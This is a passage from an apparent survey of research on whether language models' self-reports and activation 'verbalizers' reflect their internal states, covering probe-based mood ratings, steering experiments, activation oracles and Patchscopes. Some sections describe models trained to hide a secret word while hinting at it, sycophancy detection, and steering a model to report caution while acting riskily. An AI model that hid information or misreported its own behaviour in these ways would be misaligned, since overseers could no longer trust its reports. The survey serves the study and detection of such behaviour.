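Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, used probes to measure a model's internal states. They generated 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday subjects such as meal planning and sleep. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user, and a small Meta model, Llama-3.2-3B, played the assistant. After each turn, they copied the conversation, added a request for a rating from 0 to 9, and recorded the answer. The ratings covered wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Because the questions and answers never entered the original conversation, earlier ratings couldn't influence later ones.

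To build the wellbeing probe, they had the model answer neutral questions, such as how photosynthesis works, under one instruction that made it happy and another that made it sad. They then subtracted the average "sad" activation from the average "happy" one to get a direction, much as Lindsey had done for his concept vectors.

The score for a reply is how far its activations lie along that direction, averaged over the reply's tokens and five neighbouring layers. Martorell and Bianchi took this score from the reply just before the rating question, so that the question couldn't affect it.

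The digits that the model printed were nearly useless. At a typical turn, the 40 conversations produced between 1.1 and 3.9 different digits, depending on the state, and for the first eight turns every conversation got the same impulsivity rating. Martorell and Bianchi therefore used the probabilities that the model gave to all ten digits:

$$E[\text{rating}] = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i \, P(i)$$

If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, it prints 7, but its expected rating is 7.4. If the probabilities shift to 0.51 and 0.49, it still prints 7, but the expected rating rises to 7.49. The expected rating may not count as a self-report, since the model never states it. The same doubt applies to the answers that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read from inside their model.

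The expected ratings followed the probes. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. Replacing the probes with random directions gave correlations between −0.11 and 0.17. For every state except focus, the correlation was already significant at the first turn, so it probably doesn't arise only because both measures drift upwards as people chat.

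Changes over time in the ratings and probe readings matched less well. Interest and focus rose on both measures. Wellbeing ratings also rose, but the wellbeing probe stayed flat, and impulsivity ratings fell although the probe showed no clear trend. Martorell and Bianchi suggest that the ratings may pick up aspects of a state that a single direction misses. That is possible, but ratings would also change without the probe if they partly followed the length of the conversation.

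To test whether the link was causal, Martorell and Bianchi steered the model along each probe's direction at five strengths and asked for the ratings again. The ratings moved as predicted. Steering towards "happy", for example, made the model rate itself happier. In a larger, 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe accounted for up to 93% of the variation in ratings. They concluded that numeric self-reports were a viable way to track emotive states.

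I'd expect a sceptic to accept all these numbers and still resist the conclusion.

A reply's cheerfulness shows in its text, so the model might rate its happiness by rereading the conversation, as an outsider could, and the rating would still correlate with the probe. Steering doesn't establish that the rating reports an internal state either, because the happiness vector is still present while the model answers and may raise the number much as a bread vector makes a model write "bread".

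### Why the later version is called *Don't Ask*

Martorell and Bianchi's later version, retitled *Don't Ask*, is much less hopeful. It finds that asking for a rating displaces the state being rated, and that the ratings lack specificity.

The new design is larger, with eight models and 100 conversations, 40 of them on topics chosen to raise or lower one of the four states (such as another rejected job application or a noisy café). But the change of view probably has more to do with what the new design compares. The first version measured the state before the question to keep the measurement clean, so it couldn't detect any effect of the question. The later version also reads the probe at the token where the model begins its rating and at the token where it begins its next ordinary reply in the real conversation. In both places the model is about to answer a user's message, which either asks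 for a rating or continues the conversation. If the question only revealed an existing state, it should not shift the probe's score from where the conversation had left it.

The later version also adds comparison questions. Martorell and Bianchi ask not only how happy the model is, but also how happy the assistant seems, how happy the user seems, how happy the model felt while writing its last response, and how long and how formal that response was. If the happiness rating is specific, it should follow the happiness state more closely than these other ratings do. The first version's comparison with random directions couldn't test this, because it showed only that a meaningful direction predicts ratings better than a meaningless one.

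Some of the original numbers also look weaker in the new analysis. At the point where the model begins its answer, the average correlation between rating and probe across the eight models is 0.44 for wellbeing, 0.39 for interest, 0.12 for focus and 0.10 for impulsivity. These aren't directly comparable with the earlier figures, because the models, conversations and probes all differ, but the correlations for focus and impulsivity are too low to be of much use. The first version also reported that expected ratings contained 3.1 to 3.7 bits of entropy, against at most 1.1 bits for the printed digits. Ten categories can hold at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so the first version must have sorted the expected ratings into more than ten. When the later version sorts both into the same ten categories, the expected ratings have 0.85 to 1.54 bits and the most probable digits have 0.53 to 1.06.

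The displacement complicates any argument from varying reports. If asking about happiness changes the happiness state, two wordings of the question may produce two different states, and the model could be right about both. The rating would still be a poor guide to the state before anyone asked, which is usually what a researcher wants to know. The lack of specificity suggests that the ratings partly follow something other than the named state. Neither version can rule out that the ratings are relative. The question doesn't specify what a happiness of 5 is to be compared with, and the model might use the earlier conversation, as people judge sizes and weights against those they have just encountered. A probe can't reveal indeterminate content either, because whoever builds it has decided in advance that its direction stands for happiness.

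### A tool that only sounds soothing

Szeider tested four commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Their activations aren't public, so he couldn't measure their internal states and held the task fixed instead. In his impossible task, the model had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission for a new reason. With every action, the model had to briefly describe its state and rate aversiveness from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

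In one condition the model could also use the soothing tool. The tool's description recommended it for "elevated processing strain", and using it returned a message saying the system was back to baseline. In the control condition the model had a tool for checking the system's status. Szeider compared the rating that accompanied each use of a tool with the rating on the model's next action. He also tested the soothing tool with an added instruction to rate only whether submissions were succeeding and to treat the tool's language as "cosmetic".

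| Model | Change after soothing tool | Change after status tool | Change after soothing tool, with instruction to ignore its wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.48 (16 uses, not significant) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | never used the tool |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.12 |

The effect is large in three of the models. GPT-5.1's ratings had less room to fall because they already averaged 2.08 when it used the tool, and the difference between its two tools wasn't statistically significant.

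A model might use the soothing tool when its rating is unusually high, in which case the next rating would probably be lower anyway. Szeider replies that the models also chose when to use the status tool, and their ratings fell less after they used it. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because only the soothing tool's description suggests using it when strain is high. Changes over whole sessions are better evidence. Grok's average rating rose by 2.78 points from the early to the late part of a session when it had the status tool, but by only 1.26 when it had the soothing tool, a difference that the timing of tool use wouldn't produce.

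Szeider also separated the tool's description from the message it returned. The soothing description with a plainer message produced an average fall of 1.29 points, about as large as the full effect. The soothing message with a plainer description had no effect on GPT-5.1 and a smaller effect than the full treatment on Opus and Grok, though it worked just as well on Gemini. (The plainer description still promised "a fresh start", so it wasn't entirely neutral.)

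The instruction to ignore the wording failed in Gemini and Grok, the only two models that used the tool often enough to test it. Opus never used the tool. Gemini's figure of −2.41 overstates the effect because the analysis weighted every run equally, even though one run supplied 17 of the 45 uses and showed almost no change after them. Averaging over uses gives −1.71.

Szeider offers two readings. The model's internal state may have stayed the same while the model wrote what suited a story about relief, or the description may have changed that state and the model accurately reported the change. He compares the second reading to a placebo. When a patient takes a sugar pill and says the pain has eased, doctors don't accuse the patient of misreporting, because the expectation of relief may have reduced the pain. Finding that the description caused most of the effect doesn't settle which reading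 is right, since placebos also work through what people are told about them.

The placebo reading is plausible for language models in particular because they compute their states from text. That text includes sentences about relief as well as rejection messages, so a report that fails Szeider's test may still track the content of the model's state. Szeider's narrower conclusion, that a falling rating is no evidence that the task is going better, holds on either reading.

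The results with the added instruction are harder to reconcile with a placebo. That instruction made the rating about the submissions, which were still failing. An eased internal state might explain why Gemini and Grok gave lower ratings, but it wouldn't make those ratings correct unless the models had ignored the instruction and kept rating their strain. The short descriptions also fit poorly with a placebo. The share of positive ones rose only from 34.5% to 39.4% after the soothing tool, and the change wasn't significant. If the model's state had eased by more than a point on a seven-point scale, one might expect its descriptions to show it. However, Szeider sorted them only into positive, negative and neutral, which could hide smaller changes.

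The ratings could also be compatible. A message that the system has returned to baseline might change what the model counts as a 4, so that it gives the same strain a lower number. Szeider's design excludes only a change in the task, so it can't distinguish this shift in scale from a change in the state or from a report that merely suits the story. A similar experiment on an open model could run a probe before and after the model uses the tool, and check whether its behavior also changes, for instance whether it persists longer with the submissions.

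### Fixed intervention, misleading examples

In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), Konrad removed the doubt about a changing state by asking a model about a state it wasn't in. He first steered the model towards one of four emotions (joy, anger, fear or calm), asked how it felt, and recorded its answer. Then he asked the same model, without any steering, to predict the exact answer it would give under, say, joy steering. The prediction prompt couldn't change the right answer, because he had already recorded it.

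Some prompts contained examples of earlier answers, and these came from steering towards the wrong emotion. Konrad measured how far the examples misled the model. For a report *R*, with joy as the emotion in the question and anger as the source of the examples, the measure is

$$\Delta = S(R, Y_{\text{anger}}) - S(R, Y_{\text{joy}})$$

where each *Y* is the recorded answer under that steering. *S* is the overlap in content words, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for the same set of words. A positive Δ means that the report is closer to the answer for the wrong emotion.

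| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four examples from the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Structured answer, examples unlabelled | +0.012 | +0.053 | +0.067 |
| Structured answer, examples labelled correctly | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Structured answer, examples labelled falsely | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

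The misleading examples pulled all three models towards the wrong answer. With eight examples instead of four, the pull grew to about +0.11 in Qwen and Gemma and +0.18 in Llama. When Konrad replaced the text of the example answers with a placeholder, the pull disappeared or nearly did, so the models were responding to the content of those answers.

With correct labels, the structured prompts said that the examples came from anger steering and the question was about joy steering, and told the model to ignore what the examples said. The pull was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all three models. With false labels, the prompts said that the same examples came from joy steering and told the model to use them. This produced a clear pull in Gemma and Llama but none in Qwen. Konrad suggests that Qwen's steering may have been weaker or that Qwen may respond less to the prompt, and doesn't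 take the result as a sign of better self-knowledge.

Konrad supports the experiment by arguing that accuracy alone can't show whether a model's reports depend on its internal state. Given a model whose reports do depend on its state, a second system could draw its answers to each prompt at random, with the same frequencies as the model, and never consult any internal state. The two would produce the same transcripts and accuracy scores, and would differ only when someone changed the state but not the prompt. Konrad therefore wants benchmarks to check whether reports stay the same when the examples change but the intervention doesn't.

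The argument is sound, but the experiment supports a smaller conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The joy-steered answer would score −0.957 for Qwen, −0.751 for Gemma and −0.900 for Llama. Without any examples, the models' predictions went only about 1% to 3% of the way towards the right answer, so the misleading examples could not make them much less accurate. Correct labels only brought the predictions back to being about equally unlike both answers, so they didn't produce accurate reports either.

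The measure also discards common emotion words before comparing answers, so a model that predicted a joyful reply in its own words might get no credit for it. In one typical case from Llama, the joy-steered answer described the model as "slightly energetic, and slightly calm", while the anger-steered answer denied that the model had emotions. Overlap with either sentence reveals little about whether the model predicted the right emotion. It was also fairly reasonable for the model to follow the unlabelled examples. The prompt presented them as the model's own previous answers and didn't mention that they came from a different intervention, so a careful person might have relied on them too.

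Because the recorded answers never change, Konrad can rule out both a change in the state he asks about and the possibility that conflicting reports are all correct. The remaining explanation is that the reports follow the examples. But nobody had steered the reporting model, so it had no joy-steered state to consult, and we can't learn from these results whether a model would be misled about a state it was actually in. Steering the model while it reads the examples would test that, but it would also bring back the earlier doubt, because the examples might then change the state. The experiment doesn't address indeterminate content, since it scores the wording of answers and not what any activation represents.

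### The prompt against the steering vector

Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, compared the effects of changing the prompt and changing the activations. He asked Llama 3.1 70B to make 1,000 numbered observations of its own processing and counted words such as "shimmer" and "pulse". He used a neutral prompt and one in which he told the model that it was "statistical pattern-matching with no interiority". In half the runs he also steered the model's activations along a direction that separates its self-examination from ordinary description.

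Without steering, the model used 13.84 of these words per 1,000 characters under the neutral prompt and 10.50 under the dismissive one. Steering raised the figures to 16.59 and 13.55. Dadfar divides the differences by the spread of the results, which gives 1.17 for the prompt and 0.59 for steering, and concludes that the prompt matters about twice as much. The raw differences are much closer, at 3.3 words for the prompt and 2.8 or 3.1 for steering, depending on the prompt. The prompt's effect therefore looks larger mostly because the results varied more among steered runs, and a different steering strength might well have changed which effect was larger.

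Dadfar suggests that the prompt works like a permission gate that controls how much introspective content reaches the output. If so, the internal state would stay much the same while the report changes. But he also found that, before the model had written anything, neutral and other introspective prompts activated the steering direction about two and a half times as strongly as dismissive ones. So the prompt had changed the internal state as well, and we can't tell from this design how much of the change in vocabulary came through that state. The vocabulary may also have changed because a model that has just read "pattern-matching" continues in the same style.

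The vocabulary carried some information about the activations. Across runs, the model's use of words like "loop" and "recursive" correlated (at 0.44) with how well the size of its activations at one token predicted their size at the next. The correlation disappeared when the model wrote about roller coasters and other things that loop. But this predictability is a property of the activations themselves, and a model could describe it correctly without revealing anything about what they represent.

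### Reported risk-taking and actual risk-taking

If a report follows the state that guides a model's behaviour, changing that state should change both the report and the behaviour. In October 2026, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues tested this on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered each model while it filled in two questionnaires and played two games of chance. In one game the model turns over cards, and in the other it pumps up a balloon. Each extra card or pump adds to the reward and to the risk of losing it.

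The effect of a steering vector depended on how Kocielnik and colleagues had made it. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none of 40. Vectors built from the model's own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. Vectors built from instructions to take risks in a particular game seemed to change both. But when the researchers removed cues such as references to large quantities from these vectors, only 32% of their effect on behaviour remained.

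The vectors that changed reports were nearly at right angles to those that changed behaviour, so moving the model along one hardly moves it along the other. Kocielnik and colleagues could combine them to make a model report caution while taking more risk, or the reverse. They succeeded in 69% to 89% of their attempts to set reports and behaviour in opposition, depending on the model.

Because the same vector was added both times, it is hard to attribute the gap between reports and behaviour to the prompts alone. The vector may still have had different effects in the two settings, since it was added to different activations. The results also don't show that the questionnaire answers are false. The answers may accurately track a state that represents the kind of character the model is presenting, in which case the reports of caution and the risky play would reflect different states. It would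 then be a mistake to read the answers as reports of the state that drives the model's choices, however consistent they were.

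## Putting different questions to the same activation

Steering a model the same way in two conversations still leaves it in two different states. Researchers can avoid this by saving an activation from one run and copying it into runs on several new prompts. If the answers then differ, the cause can't be a difference in the copied activation.

### Copying an activation into a new prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe a general way of doing this. The researcher runs a model on a source prompt and saves the activation *h* at one token and layer. The researcher then runs the model on a target prompt with a placeholder in it, such as "Tell me facts about X". At a chosen layer, the saved activation replaces the one the model has computed for X:

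$$h_X \leftarrow f(h)$$

If the same model does both runs, *f* can leave the activation unchanged, but if the models differ, *f* has to translate it. The model in the second run then finishes its computation and writes a reply.

The second run doesn't include the source prompt, so any information about that prompt has to come from the activation. But the remaining layers can add information the model learned in training. Given the activation for "France" and the prompt "The capital of X is", a model may output "Paris" whether or not the activation contained anything about Paris. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the later computation can recover the information from the activation.

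In one example, they copied the activation for the last word of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers. The model's descriptions changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression, and then to Alexander. SelfIE, which Chen and colleagues published the same year, works in nearly the same way. It inserts the activation into an early layer while the model processes a prompt asking for an explanation.

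Neither method requires training. In LatentQA, by contrast, Pan and colleagues trained a model on activations paired with written questions and answers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of questions. Their oracle receives a prompt with a layer number, some placeholders and a question. At each placeholder, they add the saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, after rescaling *v* to the same length:

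$$h' = h + \|h\| \, \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Because of the rescaling, the oracle receives only the activation's direction, so it can't distinguish activations that differ only in length. The question comes after the placeholders and the oracle processes text from left to right, so *h'* doesn't depend on the question.

The training set's roughly one million examples were questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and requests for up to 20 tokens of the text before or after the activation. Karvonen and colleagues then tested an oracle on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing interpretability method.

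A verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation and describes it in words. Not every verbalizer gives a self-report. Patchscopes and SelfIE come closest when an unmodified model describes its own activation, because an accurate answer then depends causally on the model's own state. But the prompt presents the activation as the meaning of a word and doesn't indicate that it is a state of the model.

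An oracle's answer is further from a self-report, even when the oracle is a copy of the model it reads, because it has been trained to give a certain sort of answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, acknowledge that explanations from a retrained copy aren't self-explanations in the strictest sense. An unrelated model's answer isn't a self-report at all, although it may still be good evidence.

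### Different answers and conflicting answers

Suppose a model reads that a town is at 30 degrees Celsius, and a researcher copies the activation from the end of the sentence into three prompts. The answers below are invented.

| Prompt | Answer | Temperatures that fit the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does "X" mean? | A hot summer's day | About 27 to 40 degrees |
| Which words come after X? | "in the shade this afternoon" | Almost any |
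| Is X below freezing? | No | 0 degrees or above |

The answers have almost nothing in common, but all of them fit 30 degrees. Let *A(q, r)* be the set of contents for which *r* is a correct answer to question *q*. Two answers conflict only if no content belongs to both sets:

$$A(q_1, r_1) \cap A(q_2, r_2) = \varnothing$$

If the model had said that X was below freezing, that answer would have conflicted with its definition of X, and at least one of the two would have been wrong unless the activation's content was indeterminate. The continuation hardly constrains the content, since a sentence about a town at 30 degrees can continue in many ways.

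A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations down into features, like those that Macar and colleagues traced. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) inserted individual features into Google's small Gemma 2B and asked it, "What is the meaning of the word X?" One feature responded to words beginning with "Char". The model sometimes defined it as a gift, which fits "charity", and sometimes as something pleasant, which fits "charming". When they instead asked the model to repeat X four times, it partly recovered the spelling.

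This feature tracks a spelling, so it has no word meaning to define. The conflict between "a gift" and "something pleasant" as definitions of one word shows that the question didn't suit the feature. It is no reason to think the feature's content is unclear.

An automatic comparison can also misclassify different answers as conflicting. Kharlapenko and colleagues used a language model to compare these self-explanations with existing descriptions of the same features. They examined 100 pairs that the model had marked as disagreeing and found that, even by their stricter standard, both descriptions were correct in at least 29.

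A copied activation may still differ in content from the original. On accounts like Shea's, a state's content depends on the processes that use it, and a prompt asking for a definition may put the activation to a use it never had in the original text. This is a reason to be cautious about calling any of the answers the right one. But this dependence on use doesn't explain why a verbalizer would give facts that the model under study never learned.

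### Whose knowledge the answer contains

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They began with a test that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalizers. In one example, a model reads a text about the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the model's activations. As a control, they gave the verbalizer's underlying model the text instead of the activations.

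The control did at least as well as the verbalizers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the LatentQA verbalizer and the control both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, LatentQA averaged 61%, the control 68% and Patchscopes 27%. Patchscopes did badly even though it gave a separate answer for every layer where the activation could be inserted and needed only one of them to be correct.

A verbalizer that never saw the text must have learned from the activations that the text was about the United States, so these results don't show that the verbalizers ignored the activations. But the test can't show whether "dollar" came from the model under study or from the verbalizer's own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also trained a separate model to rebuild the text from the activations and had an ordinary Llama model answer from the rebuilt text. This method also averaged 64%.

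To separate the two sources of knowledge, the researchers trained models on biographies of fictional people. In one version, the facts matched what a name might suggest, and the LatentQA verbalizer identified the person's country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% after the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. In another version, where both the names and the facts were made up, LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on all six questions, although the model under study had learned the answers.

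Next, they also taught the verbalizer the fantasy facts. The LatentQA verbalizer then averaged 24% when it read activations from a model that had learned the facts, and 27% when it read activations from one that hadn't. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Still, a verbalizer that only translated activations should have done much worse on the model that hadn't learned the facts. The verbalizer may not have caused every failure, though. A probe trained directly on the activations averaged only 25%, which suggests that the facts may have been hard to find there.

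The secret-word results are the best counterevidence. The word appears neither in the prompt nor in the oracle's training examples, so an oracle that names it has learned something about the model. An oracle might reconstruct the model's hints and guess the word from them, so Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, collected activations while the model wrote uninformative text. An oracle still often recovered the word from models that had learned to give hints. So verbalizers can convey privileged information, but a correct answer to a question about general knowledge is weak evidence that they have done so.

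### Familiar associations and the strength of the injection

Even when an activation carries a fact, the verbalizer may report a more familiar association instead. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) saved the activation for "broccoli" from a sentence about purple broccoli. They copied it into a prompt asking whether the color of X was green or purple, and tested both orders of the colors. Models tended to choose green. Across four models, answers matched the original sentence 18.84% less often, on average, for objects with a strongly expected color than for objects without one.

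"Green" may not be a mistake, because the question could be about broccoli in general or the broccoli in the sentence, and the activation may represent both colors. But the answer is misleading if a researcher wants to know what the context added to the activation.

Gong, Yang and colleagues' remedy is to ask the question twice, once with the activation in place of X and once with the ordinary word "broccoli". The ordinary word shows what the model would say from habit. If *l* and *l\** are the scores for a possible answer with and without the activation, the corrected score is

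$$(1 + \alpha)\, l - \alpha\, l^*$$

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that green scores 3 and purple 2 with the activation, while green scores 4 and purple 1 without it. With α = 1, the corrected scores are 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 for green and 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 for purple, so the answer changes to purple. This correction improved results by up to 33% in relative terms. It requires knowing which word the activation came from, so it wouldn't help with an activation of unknown origin.

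The strength of the injection also matters, as it does in concept injection. When Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted a feature weakly, the model gave contradictory or incorrect definitions. When they inserted it very strongly, the definitions became general enough to fit almost any word. The direction and the question stayed the same, so changing the strength alone can make a useful description wrong or uninformative.

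They tried to choose the strength automatically, using two measures. The first was how similar the model's activation at the end of the prompt was to the feature, and the second was the entropy of the reply's first word, which tends to rise as the definitions become generic. Neither measure was reliable alone, but combining them to select three explanations raised agreement with the existing descriptions from about 51% to 54%. Those descriptions came from an older model, GPT-3.5, and were often wrong, so the gain may understate the benefit.

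### Habits that oracles acquire in training

Training makes an oracle much better at answering questions, but it can also teach it to answer from something other than the model's reasoning. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, are particularly concerned about text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the text around an activation and answers from that. The standard training encourages this because one task is to predict neighbouring text. The resulting answer can be correct, but if someone asks why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning, an oracle that has only recovered the transcript has no more information than a person who has read it.

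Oracles can also have a default answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" whatever the question. When one oracle was asked whether a model was being sycophantic, its printed answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" was larger for a sycophantic case than for a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. The printed answers hid most of this information, much as printed digits did in Martorell and Bianchi's mood ratings.

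Bersia and Gaintseva found a more specific failure. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, then trained oracles on activations from these copies. An oracle trained on the model hiding "leaf" was especially bad at finding "leaf", the opposite of what one would expect.

| Oracle's training | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no secret | 94% | 99% |
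| Model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models that were trained only on the game and learned to give hints. All the oracles did worse on models that learned to refuse, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

A probe could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them. Bersia and Gaintseva traced the failure to the middle and later layers, where the oracle turns that information into an answer. The oracle may learn to ignore a word that appears in every training example because the word never helps distinguish one correct answer from another. Whatever the cause, an oracle's failure to mention a concept is poor evidence that the activation doesn't represent it.

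An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help identify its correct answers either. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word task and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The ratings contained no useful information about accuracy. For one oracle, based on Qwen3.6-27B, average confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

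### What the remedies achieve

Bauer and colleagues tried to improve the oracle's training. They had a language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the old LatentQA questions with these raised the oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. The score rose to 0.435 when they also used the model's own writing for the prediction task, supplied activations from several layers and injected them more strongly. The oracle's score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, but they say it still invents details frequently.

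An easier remedy is to ask the same question several times. On the secret-word task, an oracle's single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers for each activation and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. That left 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. Torrielli and colleagues found that agreement among 20 answers gave the best-calibrated confidence when the oracle answered freely. Repeating the question works well for errors that vary between attempts, but it wouldn't catch a verbalizer that gives the same wrong answer, such as "green," every time.

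If the researcher can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one is better than letting it answer freely. On the secret-word task, scoring was more accurate than free answers for all four oracles, and more than twice as accurate for one. Torrielli and colleagues think that generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the right word when the oracle answers freely. Using a list excludes these words, but it also prevents the oracle from giving an answer that the researcher hadn't thought of.

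In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) make text inversion an explicit step. One model reconstructs the source text without access to the question, and a separate model answers from the reconstruction alone. A researcher can read the reconstruction to check whether a mistake in the answer was already there. They improved the reconstructions by generating several, scoring how well each preserved the source's meaning, details, names and numbers, and training the model toward the higher-scoring ones. The method scored up to 17.1 percentage points higher than the strongest existing verbalizer on questions about the gist and 9.3 higher on questions about details.

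The repeated rounds of training that gave the best results also left between about a quarter and a half of the reconstructions highly repetitive. More importantly, Zhao and colleagues score the answers against the source text, so a perfect score would show that the activation preserves the text but would not show what the model has concluded from it.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, which comes closer to testing for unstated conclusions. Concept Lens generates candidate concepts and then scores each one against the activation, rather than accepting a description just because a model assigns it a high probability.

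To propose candidates, it starts from a lens, a method that ranks single tokens by how strongly an activation favours them. If "black" ranks highly, the model completes it in light of the source text, perhaps as "black hole". To score a candidate *C*, it asks the model to remember the concept while reading an unrelated fact about Paris. It then averages the activations *h* over selected tokens *t* of that fact:

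$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t \,\big(h_t(C) - \mu_t\big)$$

Here μ is the typical activation at that token regardless of the concept, and the weights α sum to 1. The score is how closely this vector's direction matches that of the original activation, after a conversion that accounts for the difference in layers.

Gong, Huang and Wang tested five models on 2,400 prompts that required an unstated intermediate concept, such as working out "black hole" to answer "event horizon". Concept Lens placed the right concept in its top ten for 36.6% of prompts with one lens and 54.5% with another. An earlier method that needs a prepared list of concepts did so for 21.7%. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and lens. Most of the failures therefore occurred because Concept Lens had not proposed the right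 concept as a candidate.

They also gave a model two versions of a puzzle, one of which contained a contradiction. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times, but for the contradictory version Concept Lens highlighted "contradiction between the statements", which the answer did not mention. The candidate concepts come partly from a reading of the source text, so some of this could be text inversion again, though the scoring step gives some protection by comparing each candidate with the activation. The resulting report is still relative to context, because a high rank shows only that a concept fits the activation better than the others on the list.

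### Whether a model explains itself best

Li, Guo and colleagues asked whether a model has an advantage in explaining its own activations. They trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, using existing descriptions as the correct answers, and tested them on new features and on whole activations. For features, a judge scored how closely each description matched the existing one. For whole activations, they measured how well the description predicted which tokens would produce similar activations. Both scores are out of 100.

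| Model giving the explanation | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained its own internals better than Qwen or the much larger Llama explained them. However, two closely related models did about as well on its features, and one of them also did about as well on its whole activations. The larger Llama improved considerably when Li, Guo and colleagues first trained a translation between its activations and the smaller model's. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from using a similar activation format, and doesn't require anything like self-knowledge.

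Other results fit this explanation. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues used LatentQA to train Ministral to read Llama's activations, Ministral scored 0% to 20% on questions where Llama scored 41% to 84% reading its own. Zhao and colleagues gave their reader models a more elaborate translation step. Before preference training, Llama-3.1-8B still read its own activations better than a Qwen model half its size did, with overall scores of 0.458 and 0.389. After four rounds, the Qwen model was slightly ahead, at 0.624 to 0.608. A model's advantage in reading its own activations may therefore last only until other models have learned to read them.

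The advantage is also at a particular task, reproducing existing descriptions of features. These descriptions summarise which inputs activate a feature, so a model that reproduces them perfectly has learned what the feature responds to. That doesn't solve the disjunction problem, because even a complete list of the inputs that activate a feature doesn't show which of those activations are errors.

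Li, Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict what would happen to Llama's output if someone replaced one of its activations or deleted part of its input. Llama had an advantage here too, and these predictions are closer to what accounts based on use require. But a model could correctly predict that replacing an activation will change its answer from "France" to "Italy" whether the activation represented Paris, the country Paris belongs to, or the word the model was about to write.

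## Checking a description by rebuilding the activation from it

Researchers usually have no correct description of an activation to compare a new description with, but they do have the activation. One possible check is to give the description to a second model and see how closely that model can rebuild the activation from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method developed at Anthropic around this check. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) combines a verbalizer, which describes an activation in text, with a reconstructor, which turns that text back into an activation.

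### How the two models learn

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* in place of a word embedding and writes a description *z*, four or five short passages long. The reconstructor receives only *z* and runs only up to the layer that *h* came from. A final learned step turns the reconstructor's last activation into *ĥ*, an estimate of *h*.

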